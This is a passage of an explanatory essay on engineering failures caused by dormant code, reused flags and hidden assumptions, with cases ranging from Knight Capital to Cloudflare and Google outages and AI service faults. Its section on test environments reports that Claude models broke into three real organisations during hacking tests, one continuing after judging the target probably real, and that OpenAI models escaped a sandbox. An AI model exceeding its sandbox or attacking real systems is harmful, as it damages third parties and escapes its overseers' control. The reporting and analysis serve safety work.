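| Mars Polar Lander, 1999 | Probably treated a false signal from the unfolding legs as touchdown and cut the engines at 40 metres | Touchdown sensing started before it was needed |

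She found overconfidence in software, unclear responsibilities and poor communication in all or most of the cases. She also found that tests did not reproduce real flight conditions. In most of the losses the software did what its designers intended, and the error was in what they asked it to do or in how the parts worked together. The main exception was the Titan loss, which came from a typing error.

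The Titan case shows in most detail how an unneeded function can survive alongside weak checks. Because the programme had kept the roll-rate filter, someone still had to enter its constant by hand. The programme office had halved its support for monitoring software development and testing since 1994 because it considered the software mature and said it had caused no problems. The office's risk analysis covered only faults that had occurred on earlier launches, so it rated the production of constants as low risk.

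The independent checkers tested the filter with default constants instead of the flight constants. Because of company mergers, the programme had also lost the knowledge that its test equipment could run the real constants. Quality assurance staff checked that the form listing the constants had the right signatures.

The error was visible on the launch pad. A stationary rocket turns with the Earth, so its sensors should register a small rate of rotation, but the software reported a roll rate of zero. An engineer at Cape Canaveral noticed this, left a voicemail for Lockheed Martin in Denver, and e-mailed her supervisor, who was on holiday. The Denver engineers later spoke to the supervisor, who could not find her e-mail during the call. By the time he called back, the engineer who had specified the filter had left the room. Nobody in Denver spoke to the engineer who had noticed the anomaly.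 Tests just before launch used the default constants again and found nothing wrong.

### How much a safe record tells

Leveson's claim that safe use elsewhere provides no information about safety in a new setting is too strong, as the water-tank example showed. A little arithmetic shows how much a safe record can be worth. Let *q* be the share of uses in the new setting that fall within the old conditions. The failure rate in the new setting is then

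*q* × (failure rate in old conditions) + (1 − *q*) × (failure rate in new conditions).

If a program has run 300 times without a failure, and the runs were independent and typical, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate in those conditions is below about 1%. If nine in ten uses in the new setting resemble the old ones, the overall failure rate there is at most 0.9 × 1% plus 0.1 × 100%, or 10.9%. Without the record, the limit would be 100%. More trouble-free runs in the old setting could lower the limit further, but not below 10%, because those runs don't test the remaining tenth of uses.

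Her claim is stronger than it looks from the arithmetic, because she distinguishes reliability, which means doing the same thing every time, from safety, which depends on what the result does to the surrounding system. An output that was harmless with the old equipment may be dangerous with the new, even if the input is the same. The conditions that count towards *q* must therefore include the neighbouring components. On Mars Climate Orbiter the thruster equation was new, so Global Surveyor's record did not cover it. The Titan filter's earlier flights gave no assurance about a constant that an engineer had just typed in.

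To use a record, engineers therefore have to work out which conditions have changed, and this is much of the safety analysis that Leveson recommends before any reuse. But teams may not know *q*; the orbiter's managers believed it was close to one.

Leveson also says that reused software is probably less safe than new software, but five losses cannot establish this. Two of them, Ariane 5 and Mars Climate Orbiter, involved software from an earlier vehicle. Suppose, for illustration, that four in five missions reuse such software and that reuse does not affect safety. About four of the five losses should then involve it, and finding only two would be slight evidence that reuse is safer. Leveson gives no figure for how common reuse was among successful missions.

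### What inquiries can and cannot establish

The orbiter's loss shows that an accident inquiry can link a failure to a specific fault. Engineers identified the factor of 4.45 within a week, and corrected calculations gave an altitude low enough to explain the loss. Statistics on hundreds of missions could not have traced the fault to one file. An inquiry's precision depends on the evidence that survives, however, and investigators never established the cause of Polar Lander's loss. The false touchdown signal remains only the most likely explanation.

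Even good technical evidence does not settle which cause matters most, so another board could reasonably have arranged the same facts differently. NASA's rules defined a root cause as the first act or omission in the chain that people could have controlled systematically, which points towards the programming error. The rules also allowed for contributing causes. The Board alternated between individual brainstorming and group discussion, then listed eight, from staffing to the unused fifth correction. The Los Angeles Times reported that Carl Pilcher, a NASA science director, thought the more important failure was in the systems for catching mistakes, since people make them all the time.

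Leveson points out that after an accident it is always easy to describe a test that would have caught the error, but hard to prove that anyone would have chosen it beforehand. The Board's chairman, Arthur Stephenson, said that end-to-end testing would have caught the wrong units. Leveson's caution applies less here than in most cases, because the specification already stated the unit, and checking a file against its specification doesn't require foreseeing how a mission might fail. The April warning is harder to judge, because spacecraft teams presumably see many small discrepancies that turn out to be harmless, and an inquiry examines only the ones that preceded a loss.

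In 2000 NASA tried to reduce the bias that comes from investigating only failures. The orbiter's Board reviewed the results of seven other failure investigations and was also asked to consider some successful missions. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) describes how a separate group compared three successes with three failures, pairing Global Surveyor with Mars Climate Orbiter. Such pairs can show whether a suspected cause, such as a small navigation team, was also present on a successful mission. But to get a failure rate for reused software, researchers would have to list missions by whether they reused code and count the failures in each group.

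## The Knight Capital order: an old feature switched back on

On 1 August 2012, a server at Knight Capital, a brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, began running a feature that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier. In about 45 minutes, the server made trades that cost the firm more than $460 million. The faulty code was still in the program it was written for, whereas the software behind the Ariane 5 and Mars Climate Orbiter losses had moved to a new vehicle.

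The main public account comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. Its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) imposed a $12 million penalty on Knight and required the company to hire an outside consultant to review its controls. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no court tested them.

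### The history of Power Peg

Knight's order router, SMARS, received customers' orders from other parts of the firm's trading platform. For each of these "parent" orders, it sent one or more "child" orders to exchanges and other trading venues. A completed trade is called an execution.

Power Peg was an old feature of the router. It counted the shares that its child orders had traded and stopped sending more orders when the count reached the size of the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where an order could still trigger it. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it. This disconnected Power Peg from the counter, and nobody retested the feature. The fault did no harm for seven years because the code was dormant.

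The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) planned to open a new programme for orders from individual investors on 1 August 2012. Knight wrote new router code for it and reused a stale flag that had once activated Power Peg. Such leftover flags are common in large code bases. Orders for the programme would carry the flag set to "yes", which would now start the new code. Knight meant to delete Power Peg in the same update.

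From 27 July staff installed the update on a few servers at a time. A technician did not copy it to one of the eight, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check. In simplified form, the servers now ran this:

```
# seven servers
if order.flag == "yes": retail_programme(order)

# the eighth server
if order.flag == "yes": power_peg(order)
```

Suppose a customer wants 300 shares and Power Peg sends child orders for 100 at a time. Its counter would stop it after three executions, but without the counter it keeps sending orders until somebody stops the server. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were filled, but it did not pass this information to SMARS.

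### What 212 orders cost

The market opened at 9:30 a.m. The SEC counted 212 parent orders that reached the defective code, all of them small orders from individual investors. Dividing its totals by 212 orders and by 2,700 seconds gives these averages:

| | Total | Per parent order | Per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executions | over 4 million | about 19,000 | about 1,500 |
| Shares traded | over 397 million | about 1.9 million | about 147,000 |
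| Loss | over $460 million | about $2.2 million | about $170,000 |

Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In 74 others, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it would have to buy back. Its own trading had moved the prices against it. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading during the 45 minutes, and the price moved by more than 10%. Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced report in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* that Goldman Sachs agreed to buy the accumulated shares at a discount. Part of the loss therefore came from getting out of the positions.

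Safeguards outside the firm did little for Knight itself. The SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, said that automatic halts in individual stocks helped limit the effect on the market, according to CMS's *SEC: Statement on Knight Capital Group trading issue* (2012). The Trade reported that the exchange reviewed trading in 148 stocks and cancelled trades in only six.

Knight first estimated its loss at $440 million, then raised the trading loss to $457.6 million in its third-quarter results, or $461.1 million with related costs. The firm did not go bankrupt, although *Software Development with Feature Toggles* (2019) describes it that way. The company's filing, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012), reported "substantial doubt" that it could continue. On 6 August investors paid $400 million for preferred shares convertible into about 73%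 of the common stock. Knight merged with another trading firm, GETCO, the following July.

### Unread messages and limits that nothing enforced

Knight received a warning before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. SMARS processed some orders for the new programme that were meant for pre-market trading, and from about 8:01 a.m. an internal system sent staff e-mails that named SMARS and described an error, "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 of them by the opening. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they arrived. The wording probably did not help, since it described a feature unused for nine years as disabled.

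Knight checked orders at several points before they reached SMARS, its order router, but it did not compare the orders leaving SMARS with those that had gone in. A cap on order prices did not cover the 212 orders, because Knight had received them before the market opened, for the exchange's opening auction.

Executions that matched no unfilled parent order went into a holding account. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account, but no software enforced it. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, fast enough to pass the limit within a second. The build-up was uneven and started slowly, but even at a hundredth of the average rate the positions would have passed the limit in less than a minute and a half.

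Senior staff saw positions building up in the holding account as soon as the market opened, but their monitoring tool gave no alarms, did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where these ones came from. Duncan Niederauer, the chief executive of the NYSE, said the exchange contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues found that trading volume on the exchange peaked at 9:58, at six times its recent average. It returned to near normal only at about 10:15.

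### Why the rollback made things worse

Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly, rolling them back to the previous version. That version still contained Power Peg, so further parent orders activated it on those servers too.

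The previous version had run without trouble until the week before, but no order had carried the flag during that time. The rollback restored the old code, while incoming orders still followed the new convention. A rollback is safe only if the earlier version can handle everything other systems now send it. Knight's technicians could have stopped the flagged orders at their source or disconnected SMARS, and either would have worked whichever version the servers were running.

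Rolling back was still a natural decision, because the firm had introduced new software for that day and the trouble began when the market opened. In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (Kitchen Soap, 2013), the engineer John Allspaw asked whether anyone should be surprised that people in this position return to the last version that worked. The SEC does not give a time for the rollback or separate the orders that reached the eighth server from those that reached the other seven, so it is impossible to tell how much of the loss the rollback caused.

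### What the order leaves unexplained

The SEC found only that a technician did not copy the code to one server. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) attributes this to a deployment script that failed silently, though it also describes the procedure as manual. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) adds that the script's network connections to the servers dropped. A failing script may have been the reason, but the SEC's order contains no evidence of one.

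Allspaw argued that the order compares Knight's conduct with the rules and cannot explain the accident. Engineers looking for an explanation would want to know what made the technician confident that all eight servers had the new code, and whether staff had seen e-mails like the 97 before. He wrote that statements about what a firm "could have" done describe events that did not happen and do not explain why people acted as they did. He also asked whether anyone would judge Knight's precautions so harshly if the loss had been $1,000.

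This objection is strongest against the SEC's remarks about e-mails and double-checks, because many firms that never lose $460 million presumably have unread messages and unchecked installations too. It is weaker against the findings on limits. As a commenter on the post pointed out, the SEC already required brokers to have automatic controls of this kind before the accident. The rule dates from November 2010, and Knight had to comply by 2011. Allspaw replied that the rule lets each firm decide which thresholds are "appropriate". But Knight had already set a $2 million limit for the holding account and only lacked software to enforce it.

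Knight had also received a smaller warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to generate live price quotes, costing the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added a checklist item, but it did not ask whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

### Which control would have limited the loss

Preventive controls stop faults, while containment limits the damage from faults that still occur. The rollback is a useful test of the possible controls because it put the old code back on servers that staff had updated correctly.

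| Control | Effect on the eighth server | Effect if staff rolled back the update |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting Power Peg in an earlier release | The flag has nothing to start | The previous version contains no Power Peg |
| A new flag for the new code | The flag cannot start Power Peg | The flag cannot start Power Peg |
| A second person checking the installation | Finds the missing copy | None |
| Comparing executions with parent orders | Stops the router once orders are overfilled | Same |
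| An automatic limit on positions | Stops trading at the limit | Same |

Knight planned to delete Power Peg, but in the same release that reused its flag. A deletion protects only the servers that receive it, so the old code has to be gone from every server before anyone reuses the flag. The previous version must not contain it either, or a rollback will bring it back.

Using a new flag would have been the simplest way to prevent the failure. *Miscomputation in software* (2017) suggests adding a new kind of message instead of giving an old one a second meaning. A server that does not recognize a flag can ignore it or reject the order, and with 212 small orders either outcome would have cost little. Because the flag was reused, the eighth server treated it as a valid instruction to run the old feature.

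Retesting Power Peg in 2005 might have revealed the missing counter. With a working counter, the eighth server would probably have filled each order once and stopped, so few people would have noticed that it was running the wrong feature. But nobody had a pressing reason to test an unused feature, and deleting it would have made the test unnecessary.

Comparing executions with parent orders would have stopped this loss soonest, and Knight already had the necessary information in another part of its system. The comparison does not need to be precise. Routers cancel and resend orders, so the figures may briefly disagree, but 1.9 million shares for an average small order is far beyond any reasonable tolerance. The check would also have worked regardless of why the router malfunctioned, whether because of a missed server, a rollback or an unforeseen fault.

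Power Peg's counter had been a check of this kind, but Knight accidentally disabled it during an unrelated change. Containment controls need testing like any other code. They also need to be separate from the software they supervise, or the same change can break both.

An automatic limit on positions would act later but cover orders from every system, so it might also have reduced the loss of October 2011, which did not involve SMARS. If Knight could have had only one of these controls, the limit seems the better choice, provided that it blocked orders automatically rather than relying on someone watching a screen. If trading had stopped after five minutes, Knight would have lost about $51 million at the average rate of loss. That loss would probably have been smaller, because trading volume was still rising then.

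Halting trading has drawbacks and can draw criticism. IEEE Spectrum's *“Knuckleheads” in IT Responsible for Errant Trading, Knight Capital CEO Claims* reported that Knight's chief executive, Tom Joyce, objected to a market-wide "kill switch" because it might stop all of a firm's trading when only one area had a fault. Allspaw (2019) recalled that after the NYSE stopped its own trading for several hours in July 2015 because of a technical fault, a newspaper commentary called the halt unnecessary.

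Joyce's objection does not apply to a control on a single router. According to the SEC, the SMARS router handled about 1% or more of US share trading and Knight as a whole about 10%, so disconnecting SMARS would probably have left most of the firm's business running.

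## Operators' postmortems of cloud and AI service failures, 2025 and 2026

The SEC published its order on Knight Capital the year after the loss. When an online service fails, the main public account is usually a postmortem by the company that runs it. In late 2025, Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, published long explanations of two outages on the days they happened.

In each case below, something that people or programs relied on stopped being true, or had never been true.

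| Failure | Hidden assumption | What exposed it | Time undetected | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, 12 June 2025 | Every quota policy has its fields filled in | A policy with blank fields | 14 days | Errors worldwide, for about three hours in places |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | A query returns columns from one database only | A change in database permissions | Not stated | Most core traffic stopped, for about three hours |
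| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | A rule of the "execute" type always has a result | First use of a kill switch on such a rule | "Many years" | Errors for customers with 28% of its web traffic, for 25 minutes |
| Grok, July 2025 | Retired instructions no longer reach the chatbot | An update to upstream code | Not stated | Antisemitic posts during a 16-hour period |
| Claude, August 2025 | A workaround did only the job engineers wrote it for | Removal of the workaround | About eight months | Worse answers from at least one model, for nine or ten days |
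| Gemini, 27 February 2026 | Not stated | A configuration change in a shared safety filter | Not stated | Errors on all Gemini models in Google's cloud, for two hours |
| Tests of Claude, 2026 | Test machines have no internet access | A review of old test records | About three months | Models entered three real organisations' systems |

### A check that first ran in every region at once

Every request to Google's cloud services goes through a program called Service Control, which checks that the customer has permission and is within its quota. A copy of the program runs in each region and reads its rules, called policies, from a local database. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's full report, which traces the outage of 12 June 2025 to an update two weeks earlier.

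On 29 May Google added new quota checks to Service Control. It installed the update one region at a time so that engineers could notice a bad release while it affected few customers. But the new checks ran only if a policy called for them, and no policy did yet, so the rollout finished without running the code that later failed.

At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields went into the database. The new code tried to read a missing value and had no way to handle its absence, so Service Control crashed in every region, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again. Google had released the code in stages, but it copies policies to every region within seconds because quotas apply worldwide.

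Engineers identified the cause within ten minutes. The new code included a "red button" for turning the checks off, and they finished using it everywhere within 40 minutes. In Iowa, one of the larger regions, recovery took up to 2 hours 40 minutes because the restarting copies of Service Control all queried the database at once and overloaded it. The copies did not wait for a random and increasing time before trying again, which is a standard protection. The *Incident Review* (2025) from GitLab, which hosts software projects and depends on Google's cloud, gives 2 hours 56 minutes of disruption, consistent with Google's times.

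Google's first analysis, which TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* reposted, attributed the outage to an invalid automated quota update. The full report also lists missing error handling and the lack of a feature flag as causes. That is a better explanation, because someone will eventually leave a field blank, and the software has to keep running when that happens.

Google also claims that a flag would have let it catch the fault in staging, before general release, but this is uncertain. Engineers could have used a flag to turn the checks on for a few internal projects first, but the checks would have crashed only once somebody wrote a policy for them with a blank field. If the flag had still been off in most regions on 12 June, it would have limited the damage, but if engineers had already turned it on everywhere after two weeks without problems, it would only have given them another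 way to switch the checks off.

Google plans to send out policy data in stages, as it already does with code, which seems a more direct remedy. It also intends to make Service Control "fail open", so that requests still go through when a check breaks. This does little harm for a quota check, since at worst some customers briefly exceed their allowance, but it would be dangerous for a check on who may read a file.

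### Two outages at Cloudflare

Cloudflare sells protection against automated traffic. A machine-learning model scores how likely each request is to come from a program instead of a person, using traits of the request called features. Every five minutes, a database query rebuilds the file that lists these features, and Cloudflare sends it to all its machines so that it can respond quickly to new kinds of bot.

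*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), by Cloudflare's chief executive, describes a query that requested a table's columns by the table's name. The query did not specify a database, because such queries had until then returned results from only one. At 11:05 UTC, as part of an effort to make queries safer, engineers gave users explicit access to a second database, which held the underlying copies of the same tables, so the query began to return duplicates.

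The program that read the file reserved memory for at most 200 features. About 60 were in use, so the limit must have seemed ample, as the margin for the horizontal bias did on Ariane 5. Unlike the Ariane code, this program checked its limit. When the file exceeded it, the check returned an error, but the programmers had written the next step assuming that no error could occur. The program stopped, and visitors to Cloudflare customers' websites saw error pages.

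Prince's figures are not quite consistent. He writes that the file doubled in size and that the bad version had more than 200 features, but doubling the usual 60 would give only 120. Perhaps the file held more rows than the model used.

Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its proxy, the program that handles each request, to a new one when both versions failed. The new version stopped with an error, while the old one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots also blocked real visitors. The old version's failure was less severe, because customers who did not use the scores noticed nothing, but it was harder to detect.

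At first the network failed and recovered several times because engineers were changing the database machines gradually. The query produced a good file if it ran on an unchanged machine and a bad one if it ran on a changed machine. The team initially suspected an attack, and the suspicion grew because Cloudflare's public status page, which runs on other companies' equipment, went down at the same time by coincidence. At 14:24 the engineers stopped producing new files, and by 14:30 they had sent out an earlier one. Going back to the previous version worked because no other system had given the old file a new meaning. At Knight, doing so had spread the fault.

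On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare was protecting its customers against a newly published vulnerability in React, a widely used set of tools for building websites. Its firewall stores the start of each request in memory for inspection, and engineers were gradually raising the amount stored from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte (Cloudflare, 2025). An internal tool for testing new firewall rules could not handle the larger size, and nobody needed it that day, so the engineers turned it off.

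They did this with a kill switch, which had worked in several earlier incidents. This time the rule they disabled was of a type called "execute", which runs a further set of rules, and nobody had used the switch on that type before. The switch correctly skipped the rule. A later step, which collected the results, looked roughly like this:

```
if rule.action == "execute":
    rule.execute.results = results[rule.execute.index]
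```

The rule had not run, so the `rule.execute` object did not exist. The program raised an error and the proxy returned error pages from 08:47 until 09:12. The fault affected customers who were still on the old proxy and used Cloudflare's standard set of firewall rules.

Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes the company as "burned by a system designed to improve reliability". The staff had followed the standard procedure, but their earlier successes with the kill switch had involved other types of rule. Emergency controls are especially likely to contain such faults, because people rarely use them and each emergency may call for a combination that nobody has tried. A test that disabled one rule of each type would probably have found the error.

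Cloudflare points out that the new proxy, written in Rust, did not have this fault, and that languages with strong type systems prevent it. Such languages make programmers declare whether a value may be missing. But in November the Rust version was the one that crashed. Rust requires programmers to handle a possible error but does not ensure that they handle it well, and in this case they had told the program to stop.

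Both outages spread quickly because Cloudflare sent the feature file and the kill-switch setting to its whole network at once. It needs some of that speed because attackers change their methods quickly. After November it planned to release such data gradually, with automatic health checks, and to have its programs fall back to a known good state when they receive a bad file. It had not finished this work by 5 December. Falling back can mean letting traffic through without a bot score, which a customer under attack might not want, so Cloudflare says some services will probably let customers choose whether to allow this.

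### Old instructions and a removed workaround

Companies steer a chatbot with standing instructions, which their software adds to the user's messages. Engineers store and assemble these instructions with ordinary code, so old ones can come back the same way an old feature can.

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers questions on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler on 8 July 2025. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to code upstream of the chatbot added a set of retired instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI said the fault was unrelated to the language model itself.

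xAI's staff noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July. They ran experiments, including ablations, in which researchers remove one part at a time and see what changes. They identified three instructions as the cause. One told Grok to speak bluntly and not to fear offending "politically correct" people. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. Under these instructions, xAI said, Grok followed the tone of earlier posts in a thread even if they were hateful.

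This resembles Knight's reactivation of Power Peg, except that the dormant part was text. xAI left the old instructions where an update could pick them up, and apparently nothing checked the finished prompt before it reached the model. The age of the instructions would matter because the same sentence can affect models differently. Wording that made an earlier Grok slightly informal might have had a much stronger effect on a later one.

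Several journalists found xAI's explanation incomplete. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had also changed Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The company's thread blamed only the retired text. Ha (2025), in *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist & antisemitic posts*, notes that xAI left out reports that its newest model seemed to consult Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. He quotes the historian Angus Johnston, who called the company's explanations "easily falsified". Engadget adds that some of the Nazi references appeared without any prompting, which fits poorly with the idea that Grok was only echoing users.

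The retired and the published instructions pushed Grok in the same direction, so better replies after removing the old ones would not show how much the new one had contributed. To separate their effects, xAI would have had to test Grok with neither set, with each set alone and with both, but its thread gives no such comparison. The reactivated text probably explains part of what happened, but how much is unknown. xAI had also blamed an internal lapse before. Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, recalls that when Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations in May 2025, xAI attributed this to a "rogue employee".

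Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a failure involving code that engineers had removed. Anthropic runs its Claude models on several kinds of chip, including Google's TPUs. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software then picks one at random from the most likely. The failure occurred in this last step.

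In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers found that the likeliest token sometimes disappeared on TPUs when randomness was set to zero, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they traced the problem to a precision mismatch, with some steps using 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers. For example, probabilities of 0.4002 and 0.4001 both round to about 0.4004 in the 16-bit format, so a 16-bit step treats the two tokens as tied while a 32-bit step ranks the first higher. When steps rank tokens differently, they can discard the likeliest one.

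The engineers rewrote the code so that the steps agreed, and removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause. They had, but the workaround had also been hiding another fault. To save time, the software used an approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. The method was supposed to be inaccurate only about very unlikely tokens, where errors matter little. But a fault in the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made the method's results completely wrong. This happened only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests that a chip processes together).

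Anthropic confirmed the fault on its Haiku 3.5 model and withdrew the change there on 4 September, nine or ten days after releasing it. It withdrew the change from Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported matching symptoms. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the change there too. The fault was hard to study because it appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on.

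During the investigation, the engineers found that the exact method was no longer much slower than the approximate one, so they switched to it. Speed had been the original reason for the approximation, but nobody had measured the difference again. If they had compared the new code with the exact method at each batch size in use before removing the workaround, they might have found the fault, although a short test can miss an intermittent one.

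Two other faults overlapped with this one. From 5 August, some requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected only 0.8% of requests, but a routine change in how the company distributed traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up requests usually went to the same wrong server, so a few users were affected much more often than these percentages suggest. From 25 August, a wrong setting on the TPU servers occasionally made Claude produce Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions.

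Anthropic admits that its evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting. An average score can easily hide a fault that affects few requests. Suppose the right server answers 80% of test questions correctly and the wrong one 60%. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the average falls by 0.16 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves a score of 80% on a 1,000-question test by about 1.3 points either way. If 16% go to the wrong server, the average falls by 3.2 points, which is probably noticeable, but only if the test questions take the same route as customers' requests. Anthropic's privacy rules, which limit engineers' access to conversations, also slowed the search for the cause. The company has since said that it will run quality tests continuously on the systems customers use.

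A fault in a shared component can affect many models at once. Google Cloud (2026) reports that on 27 February 2026 a configuration change to the safety filter used by all Gemini models disrupted service for 1 hour 58 minutes. For certain requests, the change opened a code path that eventually disabled part of the filter's capacity. Customers then received overload errors from seven models, from Gemini 2.0 to preview versions of 3.0. Products built on Gemini, including Google's AI support agent, also failed. Automated monitoring alerted engineers after 17 minutes, and they restored the earlier configuration and added capacity.

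A company that had planned to switch to another Gemini model in an emergency would have gained little that morning, because requests to the different models passed through the same filter. A fault in the filter could therefore affect both the primary and the backup, as a shared fault did with the identical guidance units on Ariane 5.

### Test environments with an open connection

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during tests of the models' hacking skills. Irregular, an outside company, ran the test environment. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the cause. Anthropic had told the models in its prompt that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected without either company's knowledge.

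Anthropic had therefore assumed that the machines were isolated and told the models that they were. SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. This suggests that the two companies understood the set-up differently and that neither checked its understanding against the machines. In some runs the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. In one incident, however, the model continued after concluding that the target was probably real, so the false statement does not explain all of the models' behaviour.

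*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) dates the earliest incident to April. Anthropic found it only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 test runs. It halted its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and identified the three incidents the next day. By the end of July it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

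All three incidents happened in the environment of one testing partner, Irregular. The OpenAI case had a different cause, because OpenAI had isolated its environment and the models got out through a previously unknown software vulnerability. At Anthropic, a program that tried to reach an outside address before each test would have shown that the connection was open. Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck told SC Media that testers should block outgoing connections by default and log every attempt. With connections blocked by default, a forgotten setting would leave the machines isolated.

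### What companies publish about their own failures

A company that explains its own failure also decides how to classify it, and several of the companies here rule out an explanation that would have been worse for them. Prince states that no attack caused the November outage, which matters to a firm that sells protection against attacks. Anthropic writes that it never lowers the quality of its models because of demand. It described the 2026 incidents as closer to an "operational failure" than to a fault in the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend). These statements may all be true, but outsiders can do little to test them.

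Outside evidence tends to confirm the symptoms and timing of a failure but not its cause. The network monitoring company ThousandEyes (2025) recorded that Cloudflare's error pages in November lacked parts that the proxy normally loads. This is consistent with a proxy crash, but ThousandEyes took its explanation of the crash from Cloudflare. GitLab could time Google's outage from its own systems, but it could not see the blank fields. Journalists could question xAI's account because xAI published some of Grok's instructions, so they could see that one had changed a few days before.

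Admissions that embarrass the company deserve more trust than statements about what would have prevented a failure, because those statements usually point to a measure that the company already plans to take. Cloudflare admitted that it had not finished the repairs it promised after its November outage. Google admitted that its status page had failed along with its other services, which delayed its first notice to customers by about an hour.

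The accounts also contain small contradictions. Prince's text says the November outage began at 11:20, but his timeline says 11:28. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, about three hours later, yet Cloudflare's recovery plan, published a month afterward, gives the duration as about two hours and ten minutes (Cloudflare, 2025). Anthropic dates the release that exposed the compiler fault to 25 August in one passage and 26 August in another. Most of these contradictions probably arose because the companies wrote quickly, and none changes the explanation of the failures. The Ariane 5 board could compare documents from several partners, whereas readers of a company's postmortem can only ask the company.

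Companies choose which failures to write about. According to an archived Google Cloud help page, every incident gets an internal postmortem, but Google publishes a report only when the impact is very wide and serious. Anthropic writes that it does not usually share this much technical detail about its infrastructure. Published cases are therefore mostly large outages or problems that many users had already noticed. A fault that made a model's answers slightly worse for a few customers might never be reported publicly.

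## Studies of feature flags that outlive their purpose

Postmortems cover dormant code only when it has run by accident. To learn how much dormant code exists, researchers have to search programs that are working normally. Feature flags make the search easier because each flag has a name, and a project's version history shows when developers added or removed it.

### How a flag works and when it has served its purpose

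The tank program called a function, `flag_is_on`, to choose between two branches. In a large service, such a function often looks up a percentage that the company stores outside the program:

```
function flag_is_on(name, user):
    share = stored_share(name, otherwise = 0)
    return hash(name, user) mod 100 < share
```

The hash turns the flag's name and the user's identity into a fixed number, so the same user always gets the same answer. If the stored share is 5, about 5% of users get the new feature, and if it is 100, everyone does. Engineers can change what every user sees by editing that share. If the lookup finds no stored share, the function uses a default of 0.

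Hodgson's four kinds of flag wait for different decisions:

| Kind of flag | Decision it waits for | What should happen then |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Whether the new feature works for everyone | Delete the flag and the unused branch |
| Experiment | Which version does better | Delete the flag and the losing version |
| Kill switch | None, since staff may need it in any emergency | Keep it and test it |
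| Permission | None, while customers pay for different features | Keep it, perhaps as an ordinary setting |

The stored number does not show which kind a flag is, because a never-needed kill switch and a forgotten release flag can both stay at 100 for years. Even a release flag at 100 may not be stale. SiliconANGLE (2020) quotes engineers at Uber, the ride-hailing company, who found it "surprisingly nontrivial" to tell whether a flag was stale, because a developer may not be ready to remove one that already applies to everybody.

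*Software Development with Feature Toggles* divides a flag's life into five phases: deciding whether it is needed, designing it, adding it to the code, using it and removing it. Developers often put off removing a flag because the program works just as well with it still in the code.

### Why flags multiply the number of configurations

Each on/off flag doubles the number of possible configurations of a program, so *n* independent flags allow 2ⁿ configurations, and 10 flags allow 1,024. GitLab had 403 flags in August 2025, which would allow a 122-digit number of configurations if the flags were independent. Nobody can test them all, and Hodgson suggests testing only the combinations a team expects to use in production. This is sensible, but it leaves out accidental combinations such as the one that started Power Peg at Knight Capital.

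The formula overstates the testing needed when most flags don't interact. If ten flags form five pairs, and flags in different pairs never affect the same result, 20 tests are enough, four for each pair. Developers can only use this shortcut if they know which flags interact, which is one reason *On the Interaction of Feature Toggles* searched five open-source projects for such links. Removing any settled flag halves the number of possible configurations.

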